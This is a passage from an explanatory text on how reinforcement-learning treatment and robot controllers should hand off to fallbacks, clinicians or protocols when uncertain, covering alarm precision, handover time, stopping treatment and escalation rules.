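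In the test, the tool selected 13% of steps for a query, compared with 15% for an ordinary deep Q-network. At the tool's rate, 120 decisions a day would mean about 16 questions for ward staff. But both the patients and the expert were simulated. Every method also scored 1.0 on safety, measured as the share of recommendations that pass fixed rules on vital signs and drug conflicts, so the experiment cannot show that the queries made treatment safer.

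The queries are also meant to collect training data from the expert, not to act as a runtime alarm. The tool stores uncertain cases until it has enough for a batch, then sends the expert a varied selection. Future patients may benefit from this, but the current patient may need an answer before the batch is full. For immediate protection, the tool relies on its fixed rules. If oxygen is critically low, for example, it switches to a conservative treatment and asks for help.

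### Testing the fallback

Designers often test the detector thoroughly but assume the fallback will work. In the robot study by Ghaleb and colleagues, detection was probably the smaller problem. When they replayed recordings of the policy acting alone, a threshold of 0.5 flagged 97.1% of the failed episodes at some point, and the failures it missed were only about 1% of all episodes. With the gate in place, 23% of episodes still failed. In most of these, the gate had probably reacted, but too late or with a response that did not help.

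**The fallback must do better than the agent in the flagged state.** Suppose that 70% of unfamiliar patients survive under the agent and 80% under a standard protocol. Among familiar patients flagged by mistake, 88% survive under the agent and 83% under the protocol. Switching then gains 10 percentage points for a correct alarm and loses 5 for a false one, so it raises average survival only if more than a third of alarms are correct. If 8% are correct, as in the example in the section on failures, switching lowers average survival by 3.8 points. The response to a less precise alarm should therefore be milder, such as a second reading or a brief look by a nurse.

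With a simulator, the designer can measure these differences by saving the flagged states and running both the agent and the fallback from each one. The fallback's average performance is not a sufficient guide, because the flagged states may be hard for it too. The motion planner in the robot study, for instance, had no model of small clutter, which was one of the reasons for alarms. Of the remaining collision contacts, 28% occurred while the planner was in control, 64% during pauses and only 8% while the policy was acting normally. Pausing was therefore not a safe state, although an earlier movement may have caused the contacts that occurred during pauses.

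A learned fallback has the same weakness as the agent. Shithil and Liu trained their recovery policy on 150 to 200 demonstrations per task, in which a person steered the robot away from typical failures. The critic checks the task policy's actions, but the system carries out recovery actions unchecked. In a state unlike any of the demonstrations, the system would switch to a policy that wasn't trained for that state either.

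A doctor is a better fallback, though an imperfect one. The agent's records come from doctors' own practice, so those doctors have seldom treated the types of patient that are rare in the records. But they know things the records leave out, and they can examine the patient or ask a specialist.

**The alarm must leave enough time to hand over.** At 15 metres per second, the EQN truck needs 37.5 metres to stop at its maximum braking. If the alarm leaves less distance than that, the backup policy returns the decision to the agent while the agent is highly uncertain. In the robot study, the motion planner needed 0.5 to 1 second to find a path, and the researchers froze the simulated physics in the meantime, which is impossible in the real world. When the same planner stepped in only after a failure, success rose by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 19.7 for the calibrated gate.

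On the ward, decisions are four hours apart, which leaves plenty of time to call a doctor if the alarm comes before the dose. For a controller that acts every five minutes, the designer has to specify what the pump does until someone arrives.

**Stopping treatment is also an action.** If a vasopressor is holding up a patient's blood pressure, switching the pump off when the agent is uncertain may let the pressure fall again. If doctors gave the drug to every similar patient in the records, the agent also has no data on how such patients do without it. Keeping the current dose for a few minutes while a doctor comes will often be safer, but it is a bad choice if that dose is causing the problem.

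The system also needs a rule for handing control back to the agent. Shithil and Liu note that control can switch repeatedly near the limits of safe operation. On a ward, the dose might then alternate between the agent's choice and the protocol's. A common remedy in control engineering is to use a lower threshold for ending an alarm than for starting one.

### Responses that fit the treatment

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review from September 2026, says that many studies measure uncertainty without specifying how it should affect the system's behavior. It argues that uncertainty should determine whether the system makes a recommendation, defers, collects more information, restricts the available actions or calls a person. An agent that abstains at the right times handles fewer decisions but may be more useful to a hospital than one that always answers.

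The review adds that the right response depends on how easily the action can be undone. An unhelpful reminder from a health app does little harm, so the app can keep learning cautiously from uncertain cases. Decisions about a drug or a device need evidence beforehand and close supervision. The review also treats the clinician as part of the system. Clinicians may accept, change, delay or ignore a recommendation, and they may trust it too much or tire of its alerts. A fallback protects patients only if it works in practice, so a test should record how long clinicians take to respond and how often they overrule the agent.

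In *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (May 2026), Singh, Gupta and colleagues apply similar ideas to chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. They propose sending decisions with high uncertainty or high risk to a clinician. They also separate clinical actions, such as changing a drug, from operational ones, such as booking a blood test or phoning the patient, which the agent may carry out by itself. Sometimes the agent should take a measurement instead of changing a treatment when nobody could observe the effect of the change yet.

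One proposal is to add a trigger that does not depend on the agent's confidence. If a patient makes no progress for much longer than the treatment normally takes to work, the case goes to a clinician with higher priority. For high blood pressure, the suggested limit is eight weeks. This rule could catch cases where all the networks agree but are wrong, though only after weeks of ineffective treatment.

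A rule based on unfamiliarity could act sooner than a limit on time without progress. It would refer every patient whose measurements lie far from the training data, even if the networks agree closely. The two rules complement each other, because a stuck pump would not trigger the unfamiliarity rule at first, while the time limit responds to any cause of failure. Singh and colleagues leave it to future studies in real care to test whether acting on stalled treatment brings patients under control faster.
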